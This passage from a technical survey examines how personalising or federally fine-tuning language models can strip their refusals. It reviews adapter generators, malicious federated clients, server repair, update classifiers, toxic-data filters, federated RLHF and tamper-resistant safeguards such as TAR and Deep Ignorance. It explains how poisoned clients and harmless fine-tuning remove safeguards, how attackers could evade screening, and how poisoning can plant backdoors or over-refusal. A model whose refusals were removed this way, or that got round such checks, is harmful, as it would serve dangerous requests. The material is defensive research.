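where the patterns P₁ to P₁₆ are the same for everyone and the coefficients c₁ to c₁₆ depend on the user's text. Each B matrix has its own patterns and coefficients. For Gemma 3 1B with a rank-4 adapter, the generator adds 14.1 million weights to the phone, about 1.4% of the size of the base model, and the phone can delete them once it has made the adapter.

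Google trains the generator on the writing of thousands of people. At each step, the generator produces an adapter from some of a person's examples. Google then measures how well the adapted model predicts that person's other examples and adjusts the generator to improve the prediction. The generator also learns to imitate a model that has the person's examples in its prompt.

The team tested it on people whose writing wasn't in its training data. They used Amazon reviews (14,745 people for training and 512 for testing), Reddit posts (11,442 and 640) and titles of scholarly articles (9,682 and 2,496). The scores below are ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma 3 1B with rank-4 adapters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100.

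| Task | Base model alone | One adapter shared by everyone | Shared adapter with the user's examples in the prompt | Adapter fine-tuned on the user | Generated adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 23.1 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| Reddit posts | 22.9 | 26.7 | 23.1 | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| Scholarly titles | 5.4 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 41.7 |

The generated adapter did best on all three tasks. It improved on the shared adapter for 77% of the people who wrote reviews, 79% of those who wrote posts and 55% of those who wrote titles. It seems to use information about the person, because when the team gave it a different reviewer's examples, the score fell to 31.9, below the shared adapter's.

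But most of the improvement over the base model came from the shared adapter. For reviews, the shared adapter added ten points and personalisation added one more. A developer can test a shared adapter completely because everyone has the same weights, so on these tasks most of the measured benefit came from weights the developer can see. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, and users may care about differences in tone that it misses.

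The comparison with fine-tuning is also limited, since each fine-tuned adapter had only eight examples and two training steps. Augenstein and colleagues argue that this is realistic because mobile apps rarely have many examples of a user's past behaviour. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't cover users with long histories, for whom Geyko and colleagues found the largest gains.

The Google team didn't measure refusals. Their method trains the generator to predict what people wrote, not to refuse harmful requests, so the adapters could weaken refusals as ordinary fine-tuning can. If the shared patterns caused this, the problem could affect many users at once, but the developer would also have a good chance of finding it before release.

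### What testing in advance could establish

Generating an adapter takes little computation, so a developer could invent thousands of users, generate an adapter for each, and test how the adapted models respond to harmful requests. Augenstein and colleagues don't propose this, but their design allows it.

A developer could do something similar for adapters trained on phones by running the same training program on a server with invented data. Geyko and colleagues' results suggest this would be a reasonable substitute. Their phone-trained and server-trained movie adapters were about equally accurate, although they disagreed on 7.8% of individual predictions. This approach would be easier still for an app like the student health assistant, whose developer writes the templates and would only need to invent the smartwatch records.

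The generator's advantage is greatest with users who try to produce an unsafe adapter. Someone who controls the training on a phone can set an adapter's weights to anything, but the generator can only blend its fixed patterns, whatever text the user gives it. The developer can also include hostile text in the tests. These limits make dangerous adapters easier to search for but don't rule them out. Quite small changes to a model can disable refusals, so 16 patterns per matrix may be more than enough to do it.

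Testing a sample supports a statistical claim at best. If a share p of users would get an unsafe adapter, the chance that n randomly chosen users all get safe ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is 3,000, that chance falls below 5% once p is above about 0.1%. If all 3,000 adapters passed, the developer could therefore say with 95% confidence that at most one user in a thousand gets an adapter that fails the test. With 100 million users, that could still be 100,000 people.

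Even this claim holds only if the test users are a random sample of real users, which invented users are not. Augenstein and colleagues warn that the generator will work badly for people whose writing is unlike anything in its training data, and a test based on similar data would probably miss the same people. They recommend training the generator on real users' data inside enclaves, where a developer could also select its test users.

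To cover every user, the developer would have to restrict which adapters a phone can make. For example, it could choose 1,000 user vectors, test the adapter each one produces and ship the vectors that pass. Each phone would use the approved vector closest to its own user's. The developer would have tested every adapter in use without learning which phone had which. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the base model or the generator, and users would lose some personalisation, possibly a large part of an already small gain. The guarantee would also cover only the requests tested. The developer would not need a fixed list if it could prove that no blend of patterns can remove refusals, but no current method can prove that about a language model with a billion weights.

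All of this depends on the phone using only the generator's adapter. That is a reasonable assumption for a user who just wants an assistant that writes as they do, but a user who wants to remove the refusals could attach a different adapter or switch to an open-weight model. To block other adapters, the operating system would have to reject any that the approved generator didn't make, and the developer would need evidence from the phone's hardware, perhaps from an enclave, that the system was doing so.

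## Federated tuning of language models: three experiments on lost refusals

In federated learning, one client's data can weaken refusals for everyone who receives the global model. Phones can't yet take part in federated training of the large models people use as assistants, so researchers have studied the problem in simulations, running the server and all the clients on data-centre or desktop hardware.

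Federated instruction tuning is the most common design. Each client trains a LoRA adapter on its own set of requests and answers. The server averages the adapters, and the global model is the base model with the averaged adapter attached.

### Three malicious clients out of ten

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some clients train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. They used ten clients, three of them malicious, and Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, and each trained a rank-32 adapter for ten steps on its 500 examples. The honest clients held real conversations between people and chatbots, taken from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients held examples either from BeaverTails, a public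 dataset for safety research, or from another language model that the team prompted to write them.

After training, the team gave the global model the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and used a classifier called MD-Judge to label each answer safe or unsafe. The scores below are the percentages of answers labeled safe.

| | LMSYS-Chat, attacked with BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, attacked with generated data | WildChat, attacked with BeaverTails | WildChat, attacked with generated data |
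| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No malicious clients | 66.2 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Three malicious clients | 26.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Best of six standard defences | 27.9 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Server repair, public examples | 44.2 | 34.3 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| Server repair, examples from another model | 84.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 72.5 |
| Server repair, examples from the model itself | 72.9 | 72.7 | 57.7 | 62.1 |

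An ordinary user would hardly have noticed the attack. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, the model scored 4.19 out of 10 for helpfulness without the attack and 4.14 or 4.19 with it. The measured loss of safety depends on how responses are judged. The model attacked with BeaverTails scored 50% on a simpler check that matches fixed phrases, rather than 26%, but that was still a large fall from 83% on the same check.

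The six standard defences, which include the median and Krum, all work by comparing the clients' updates. According to the paper's abstract, their largest gain was 4 points, though Krum gained 5.4 in the detailed results. Ye and colleagues think the defences fail because honest and malicious clients teach the model much the same habit of answering requests directly and in detail. They compared the directions of the clients' updates and found no separate cluster of malicious ones. In that test, Krum excluded two honest clients.

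The small number of clients in each round probably made things worse. Ten clients can form 120 groups of three, and 22 of these include at least two of the three malicious clients. The attackers were therefore the majority in almost a fifth of rounds, when a defence that relies on the majority would favour their updates. The team also ran federations of 50 and 100 clients with the same share of attackers. The damage was just as severe, and the two defences they tried there helped little.

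A more important limit is that Ye and colleagues started with the version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained only to continue text, not the chat version, which was also trained to refuse. The global model could learn refusals only from the honest clients' conversations, which probably explains why it answered so many harmful requests unsafely even without an attack. The experiment shows that a few clients can stop a model from learning to refuse, but it doesn't measure how many clients or rounds it would take to remove refusals that a developer had already trained in.

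Starting from a safety-trained model may help less than one would hope. According to *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), research on federated tuning usually assumes that clients also train on safety examples, because fine-tuning weakens a model's safety whatever its starting point. In the paper's own set-up, 15 of each client's 500 training examples (3%) were safety examples.

### Repair by the server

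Since the server couldn't identify the bad updates, Ye and colleagues had it average all of them and then repair the result. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the global adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some pairing ordinary requests with helpful answers and others pairing harmful requests with safe ones. The examples could come from public datasets or be written by a language model. To generate the harmful requests and safe answers, the server prompted the model for questions that a malicious user might ask, then gave each question back to the model with a reminder that it was dangerous and needed a safe response.

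Repair data from a separate, already capable model worked best. The attacked model could also write its own, but this was less effective and in one case lowered its helpfulness from 4.14 to 3.73.

The repaired models scored higher than the unattacked model when a language model had written the repair examples, and lower when the examples were public. The higher scores are probably again due to the starting model, which had no deliberate refusal training until the server provided it. When the team used another model's examples to repair an unattacked WildChat model, its score rose from 43% to 75%. Server repair is therefore best understood as ordinary safety training done after the clients have finished.

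It needs only the global adapter, so it works even if secure aggregation hides every individual update. It also preserves the differential privacy guarantee, which extends to anything the server later computes from the model without going back to users' data.

But the repair teaches refusals only for the kinds of request it includes, and the team tested it with plain harmful requests. A backdoor that responds to a secret phrase could survive, since the server doesn't know which phrase to include. Malicious clients can also make a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, they taught the global model to refuse a topic of their choice, which a test for unsafe answers wouldn't detect. If training continues after release, the server has to repeat the repair for each new version. A phone that later fine-tunes its copy may also undo the repair.

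### A classifier for adapter updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tried to stop bad updates before the server averages them. They kept most of Ye and colleagues' set-up but used newer models and rank-8 adapters. With Llama 3.1 8B and the LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails datasets, the safety score fell from 76% to 21% when two of the ten clients were malicious, and to 8% when five were. They call the model Llama3.1-8B, which is Meta's name for the version without refusal training, so this study probably has the same limitation as the earlier one.

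Their defence relies on a classifier that reads part of each update. Of the adapter's two matrices, A and B, the classifier looks only at how B has changed in the first layer of the network. It puts these changes into one long list of numbers x, divides the list by its length so that only its direction remains, and computes

s = σ(a · x/‖x‖ + c)

where σ is the logistic function, and the weights a and the constant c come from training. The result s is the estimated probability that the update is malicious, and an update counts as malicious at 0.8 or above.

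Suppose x had only two numbers, with a = (4, −3) and c = 0. An update of (8, −6) has the direction (0.8, −0.6), which gives 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 and a probability of 99%. An update of (6, 8) has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and a probability of 50%. Making either update ten times longer or shorter wouldn't change its score. Clipping, as in Gboard, limits an update's length whatever its direction, so the two methods would complement each other.

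To train the classifier, Tao and colleagues simulated a federation in which half of the clients were malicious. They collected the updates from the first ten rounds, labelled each as honest or malicious, and fitted a and c to the labels. During real training, the server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. If nearly all clients in a round look suspicious, it skips the round.

They tested three versions. One scores a client's adapter after each of its ten local training steps, another scores only the final update, and the third scores a second adapter that the client trains only for inspection. The table gives the safety scores for the setting with three malicious clients and the LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails datasets.

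| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No malicious clients | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| Plain averaging | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Best standard defence | 20.6 | 67.1 |
| Classifier, every step | 76.4 | 58.5 |
| Classifier, final update only | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Classifier, second adapter | 77.1 | 96.9 |

On Llama, all the versions restored most or all of the lost safety. On Qwen, the two that read the ordinary adapter did worse than DnC, an older defence that removes updates that are statistical outliers. They did better with other combinations of data. For example, scoring every step brought Qwen back to 92% when the harmful examples came from a language model.

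### Can the server tell bad updates apart?

Ye and colleagues concluded that honest and malicious updates look alike, while Tao and colleagues say that even a simple classifier can separate them. Both can be right, because they looked for different things. Take three updates with three numbers each:

- honest client 1: (10, 1, 3)
- honest client 2: (10, 1, −3)
- malicious client: (10, −1, 3)

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of agreement in direction, is 0.98 between the malicious client and honest client 1 but only 0.84 between the two honest clients. A defence that looks for outliers would therefore flag honest client 2. The second number in each update does identify the malicious client, but only if the server knows to check it, which it can learn from labelled examples. Real updates have millions of numbers, and honest clients differ in many of them because they have different data.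 *FedLNS* (2026), which describes another method for screening updates, also warns that such honest variation can hide malicious changes.

Tao and colleagues' plots show honest and malicious updates in clearly distinct groups, but this is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because the plotting technique uses the labels to find the view in which the groups lie furthest apart. The classifier's results on new updates are much better evidence. The Qwen results also count against the stronger reading of Ye and colleagues' claim, because DnC gained 23 points there without any labelled examples. How well malicious clients can hide seems to depend on the model.

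The need for labels is a serious weakness, however, because the server has to know in advance what harmful training data will look like. Tao and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on different examples from the same collections, and their attackers did not try to evade it. The test therefore does not show how well the defence would work against someone who knew about it and had other data.

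The classifier is also tied to one base model and one set of starting values for the adapter. The first training step changes B by a multiple of G · Aᵀ, where G is the change that training would make to the full matrix if it were trained directly. B therefore depends on A's random starting values as well as on the client's data. Two clients with identical data but different starting values would send different B matrices, and a classifier trained on one might not work on the other. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the same starting values may be hard to guarantee in real federations.

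False alarms would matter more in a large federation. With two malicious clients out of ten, scoring Llama's final updates caught every malicious update but also flagged 13% of honest ones. The 13% seems to be based on only 60 updates, from three clients in each of the first 20 rounds. If that rate held in a population where one client in a thousand was malicious, more than 99% of the flagged clients would be honest.

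The scores also became less accurate as training went on, because the global model had moved away from the one the classifier was trained on. For the two versions that read the ordinary adapter, the server therefore fixes each client's weight after 20 rounds, so a client could behave well until then and attack during the remaining 80. This approach suits ten companies training a model together much better than millions of phones, because a Gboard phone joins only a handful of rounds and the server keeps no record of which phone sent what.

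Above all, the server must have access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. A company would have to give up secure aggregation or run the classifier where its own staff can't see the updates, such as in an enclave.

### An inspection that trusts the suspect

The version with the second adapter avoids the loss of accuracy. Each client trains this adapter on its own data, separately from the main one and with fixed settings. The server never adds it to the global model. With Llama, this version caught at least 99% of malicious updates in every test and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. A client's weight in the average is (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the share of its training steps that the classifier flags. One flagged step out of ten cuts the weight to 48%, and five out of ten cut it to less than 1%.

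The server inspects a second adapter that the suspected client trains itself. A malicious client could train this adapter on harmless examples and the main one on harmful examples, and the method would not detect the difference. The near-perfect results therefore apply only to attackers who train both adapters on the same data, and the server would need proof of this to rely on the method. Clients would also need enough memory, because the second adapter doubled the reported use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

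### Users with toxic data and no ill intent

A client can damage the global model unintentionally. People's private messages contain insults, threats and dangerous questions, and a phone that trains on them may make the shared model less safe. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies clients of this kind. The University of Tokyo team started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that Alibaba had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so their experiment measures the loss of existing refusals.

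They used federated preference training. Each example consists of a prompt x, an answer y₊ that the user prefers and an answer y₋ that the user rejects. The client trains its adapter with a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability before training, and β controls how far the model may move. At the start the two probabilities are equal, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.22 with β at 1. The server then averages the adapters as usual. *OpenFedLLM* (2024), the software framework on which Ye and colleagues built their experiment, uses DPO because it needs no separate reward model and is more stable.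 A failed run is expensive to debug or restart when the training is spread over many clients.

DPO pushes the model towards whichever answer the user preferred. If the user preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, DPO directly trains the model not to refuse.

Zhu and colleagues put a filter on each client to prevent this. The filter is a version of MobileBERT, a language model with 25 million weights, which is small enough for a phone. They trained it to reproduce the labels that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion weights, gave to about 14,000 prompts. They also corrected the labels of harmful prompts that Llama Guard had missed.

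Before training, the filter checks each prompt. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, the client makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and the user's original answer the rejected one, so an example that would have trained the model to comply trains it to refuse instead. Because the filter checks only the prompt, it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question.

The federation had ten clients, two of which trained in each of 100 rounds. In the table, TAP is a program that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies, and DAN is a collection of fixed prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules. XSTest contains both unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

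| Test | Original model | Toxic data, no filter | Toxic data, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complied with plain harmful requests (AdvBench) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Complied with fixed prompts (DAN) | 83.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Complied after rewording (TAP) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| Complied with unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 24.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| Answered safe prompts (XSTest) | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
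| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.7 | 53.5 | 55.4 |

Without the filter, the attack success rate under TAP was 77%, but the original model already complied with 67% of the same requests. TAP used only 100 questions, so the difference could be partly chance. On the fixed prompts, the model trained on toxic data was a little safer than the original. The damage is much clearer for plain harmful requests, where the rate nearly tripled, and on XSTest.

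The filter reversed most of that damage without making the model refuse more safe prompts than the original did. Truthfulness fell by 13 points without the filter, and the filter restored only five of them. Training on harmless data alone lowered truthfulness by about one point.

The team also started from a version of the model without refusal training, which complied with 62.8% of plain harmful requests. After federated training on the toxic data, it complied with 58.7% without the filter and 15.8% with it. The filter's replacement answers can serve as a model's first real refusal training, as can Ye and colleagues' repair.

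Replacing the answers in flagged examples worked much better than discarding the examples, which left the attack success rate at 25.6%. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model learns nothing about what to refuse from examples it never sees. But a perfect filter would have left only harmless data, so the 25.6% rate means that the filter missed many harmful examples, that training on harmless data weakened refusals, or both. They don't report the filter's accuracy on its own, so it is hard to tell which.

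The team's toxic data also looks more like an attack than like anyone's messages. About 40% of the 16,000 prompts were harmful, and the team created many of the examples by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset. Real users presumably have far fewer such examples. The filter might then flag fewer prompts, but a phone with no flagged prompts would also get no refusals to train on.

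### Learning a shared reward instead

Federated learning can also train just the component that scores answers, leaving the server to train the language model. In Wu, Liu and colleagues' *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), each user picks the better answer from pairs of answers, and the user's device trains a selector, a model that predicts which answer the user would pick. The server averages the selectors. It then uses the language model to generate pairs of answers to its own prompts, uses the averaged selector to choose the better answer in each pair, and trains the language model on those choices with DPO.

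This produced better answers than running DPO on the clients. On a test of summarising posts, a judge model preferred the original Gemma-2B's summaries to human-written ones 67% of the time. The figure was 49% after DPO on the clients and 87% with the best selector. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily from answers it wrote than from answers in the users' data.

The arrangement is also easier to make safe, though the team didn't set out to show this. The server chooses the prompts, has access to every pair and every choice before training on them, and holds the finished weights. Without any user's data, it could test the selector by offering it a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and overrule it whenever it picked the harmful one.

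Such a check would have been useful in Wu and colleagues' own experiment, which measured the quality of the model's answers but not whether it still refused dangerous questions. For the question-answering task, the selector learned from the number of likes Reddit users gave to answers, and people may well like a helpful answer to a dangerous question more than a refusal. The best results came when the server used prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety research.

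They also describe a version with three or five selectors that decide by majority vote. The server groups clients with similar preferences, and each group trains one selector, so malicious clients could corrupt one selector and still be outvoted. But the server forms these groups from scores clients report about themselves, and malicious clients could report scores that would spread them over several groups.

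Another design keeps the scoring on the clients. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), the server sends draft answers to each group of users, a reward model held by that group scores them, and the server trains the language model on the combined scores. The reward models come from *PluralLLM* (2025), the team's earlier method for training them across groups without pooling the data. The team compared several ways of combining the scores for their fairness to people in different countries. How the scores are combined also affects safety, as an invented example with one corrupt group shows.

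| | Corrupt group | Honest group | Honest group | Average | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0 |

Averaging the groups' scores favours the refusal. Taking the highest score lets the corrupt group promote the harmful answer, and taking the lowest lets it veto the refusal. The median would give the harmful answer 0.1 and the refusal 0.8, and the server could use it because it sees every group's score. The researchers' method gives more influence to groups whose past scores were low. This is fair to a neglected minority, but a malicious group could gain influence by reporting low scores for most answers.

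More recent work moves away from a single shared reward. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that two clients may label the same pair of answers in opposite ways. It uses federated learning only to find a good starting point from which each client trains its own reward model. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, each client keeps its own reward model and a small routing component determines how to mix them. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) notes that a client's data often reflects only one kind of preference, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A personal reward model trained only on choices about helpfulness gets little training signal to score refusals highly.

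There is still little evidence about how any of this affects refusals. Srewa and colleagues used opinion surveys, and *FedRLHF* (2024), which trains language models on human feedback without collecting it centrally, used film ratings and reviews.

### Remedies for an adapter that never leaves the phone

Of these remedies, server repair is the most effective one that works with secure aggregation, but it can't be used on a personal adapter because the server never has the weights. The developer could send the repair examples to the phone instead. Ye and colleagues' 500 steps would be a lot of computation for a phone, but Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples after a short run of harmless training, so a much smaller repair may sometimes be enough.

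Zhu and colleagues' filter carries over most easily, since it already runs on the user's device and changes the examples before training. It would miss the harmless data that can also remove refusals. A developer could deal with that by building a fixed set of harmful requests paired with refusals into the training program, so that every phone trains on some of them whatever its user has written. However, comparisons between users are no longer possible. *ProtegoFed* (2026), which looks for poisoned examples hidden among honest clients' data, warns that one client's own data may not be enough for an effective defence.

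The classifier might work better on a phone than in a federation, because the developer's software would fix the adapter's starting values and no other client's updates would change the underlying model. But the classifier learned to recognise openly harmful training data, and would instead have to learn from adapters the developer had tested and found unsafe. The phone can also test the model more directly by giving it harmful requests, since it holds the finished weights.

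All of these checks depend on the user leaving them in place.

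## Tamper-resistant base models: TAR, Deep Ignorance and TamperBench

A developer that can't rely on checks on the phone could try to build a base model that stays safe whatever the user trains it on. The developer would then never need to see the adapters trained on phones. A model's safeguards are called tamper-resistant if they survive later changes to its weights. Researchers have mostly studied tamper resistance for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A model on a phone poses much the same problem, because the developer has little control over the weights after release.

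Some methods harden a finished model against fine-tuning, while others keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Hardening mostly failed when other teams tested it. Keeping knowledge out has worked much better, but it prevents only harms that depend on rare knowledge.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced an early hardening method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for about 500 steps, but can't use a large fraction of the compute needed to train a model from scratch.

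TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, the team first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to turn its internal representation of hazardous text into noise. To protect refusals, they started from the refusal training the model already had. They then repeated the following loop, 750 times for knowledge and 100 times for refusals:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
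2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and calculate which change to its weights would make it safer.
3. Apply that change to the original weights, along with a second change that preserves the model's ordinary ability.
4. Discard the copy.

Suppose a model had a single weight of 2, and the simulated attack moved it to 0.5. If the attacked copy would be safer with a slightly higher weight, TAR raises the original weight, say to 2.1. An attack that again lowered the weight by 1.5 would then end at 0.6, which is a little safer than 0.5. This is an approximation, because an attack that starts from 2.1 may not change the weight by the same amount, but it means the developer doesn't have to work out how each of the 64 steps depends on the starting weights.

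The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will ship, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. E is the average over attacks drawn at random from a prepared set. D_TR contains examples of what the safeguard should prevent, such as hazardous text, and L_TR is a loss that is low if the model is still safe on those examples after the attack. D_retain contains ordinary text, and L_retain is low if the model still handles that text well. The two λ values set how much each loss counts. For biology, the team set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

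For a piece of ordinary text x, the second loss is

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word, h_θ(x) is the list of the model's internal activations on x, and θ₀ denotes the weights before the loop began. The squared term penalises changes in the model's activations on ordinary text.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attack quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next words and so is close to guessing. This eventually held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps. For refusals, they used the DPO loss.

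The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Figures marked "after attacks" are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
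| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR kept attackers from recovering most of the dangerous knowledge but lowered the general knowledge score by about 11 points. Its results for refusals were modest from the start. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 72.5% for the ordinary model and 63.9% for the TAR model. The TAR model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

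### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the TAR models that restrict biological knowledge. They used the original software to run three of the original attacks five times each, changing the random seed (a number that determines the random choices made during training) for each run. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy only to about 45%. The best new run of each attack reached an accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

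How much this matters depends on who does the training. If a fine-tuning run removed a safeguard one time in three, an attacker who tried five times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Among honest users who each trained once, a third would lose the safeguard. Developers therefore need to know the worst result to judge the risk from attackers, and how often bad results occur to judge the risk of accidents.

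Averages can also hide the attack that matters most. Tamirisa and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke TAR, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it. This is the most relevant result for a phone, because most personal adapters are LoRA adapters. But only two of the 28 attacks in the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined used LoRA, so the failure barely affected the average. That version also claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, whereas the current one claims hundreds.

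The knowledge was apparently still in the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model only on text from the collection that TAR was meant to preserve, it recovered most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions, although that text should not have taught it anything hazardous. Even without further fine-tuning, the first TAR model they examined went from about 25% in the standard test to above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become too cautious about harmless biology questions.

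Qi and colleagues found a similar problem with RepNoise, a method that tries to remove harmful information by scrambling the model's internal representations of it. Its creators had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's harmful answers. A developer who saw only the original result could easily conclude that a RepNoise model was safe to personalise, because a user's ordinary messages seem much less dangerous than 10,000 harmful examples.

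Qi and colleagues accept that a defence can be useful without stopping every attacker, for example if it makes a model less likely to lose its refusals by accident. They compare this with a safe's rating, which may certify only that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about personal adapters, but it would need to test the model with the kind of data and training that users will have.

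### Keeping the knowledge out

If fine-tuning can easily recover hidden knowledge, a developer might do better never to teach it to the model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of the models. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

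Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 hazard-related papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. The second stage sends the rest to ModernBERT, a small language model that the team had trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Because this classifier reads only the flagged documents, filtering took little computation, less than 1% of the amount needed to train the main model.

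Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion. In the main phase, the team removed every document flagged by the word search, which was 8.4% of documents. They used the classifier only in the final phase, and only for one version of the model. The tests showed no loss of ability outside biology, but removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

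The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Two runs used LoRA and two changed all the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after training. It is encouraging that they held up against LoRA, which had been TAR's clearest weakness.

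They also withstood harmless fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which did not improve their answers to the hazardous questions. Harmless training should not bring back knowledge that a model really lacks, so these models passed a test that the TAR model failed. The same WikiText training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

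O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many, since someone who can run 100 can usually run thousands more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000, even though they were only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still read and reason about the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt. The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then put each abstract in the prompt with its question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the added danger may be limited, since anyone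 who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. But a model could help a beginner understand the passage, which their multiple-choice questions don't measure.

The team also hadn't trained these models to follow instructions or refuse requests, and the models were less capable than other open models of the same size. The experiment therefore shows that a model can still lack the filtered knowledge after a great deal of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether an assistant trained on filtered data would keep its refusals.

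### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of SafeTuneBed, is the broadest comparison of hardened models so far. It tested 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless data, one with LoRA and the other by changing all the weights. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, including data in other languages and examples that put the model's goals in conflict. The last kind alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

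The safety score comes from StrongREJECT, a test that scores each response to a harmful request between 0 and 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the response is. A higher score means a more harmful model. Unlike an attack success rate, the score is lower for a vague answer than for a detailed one.

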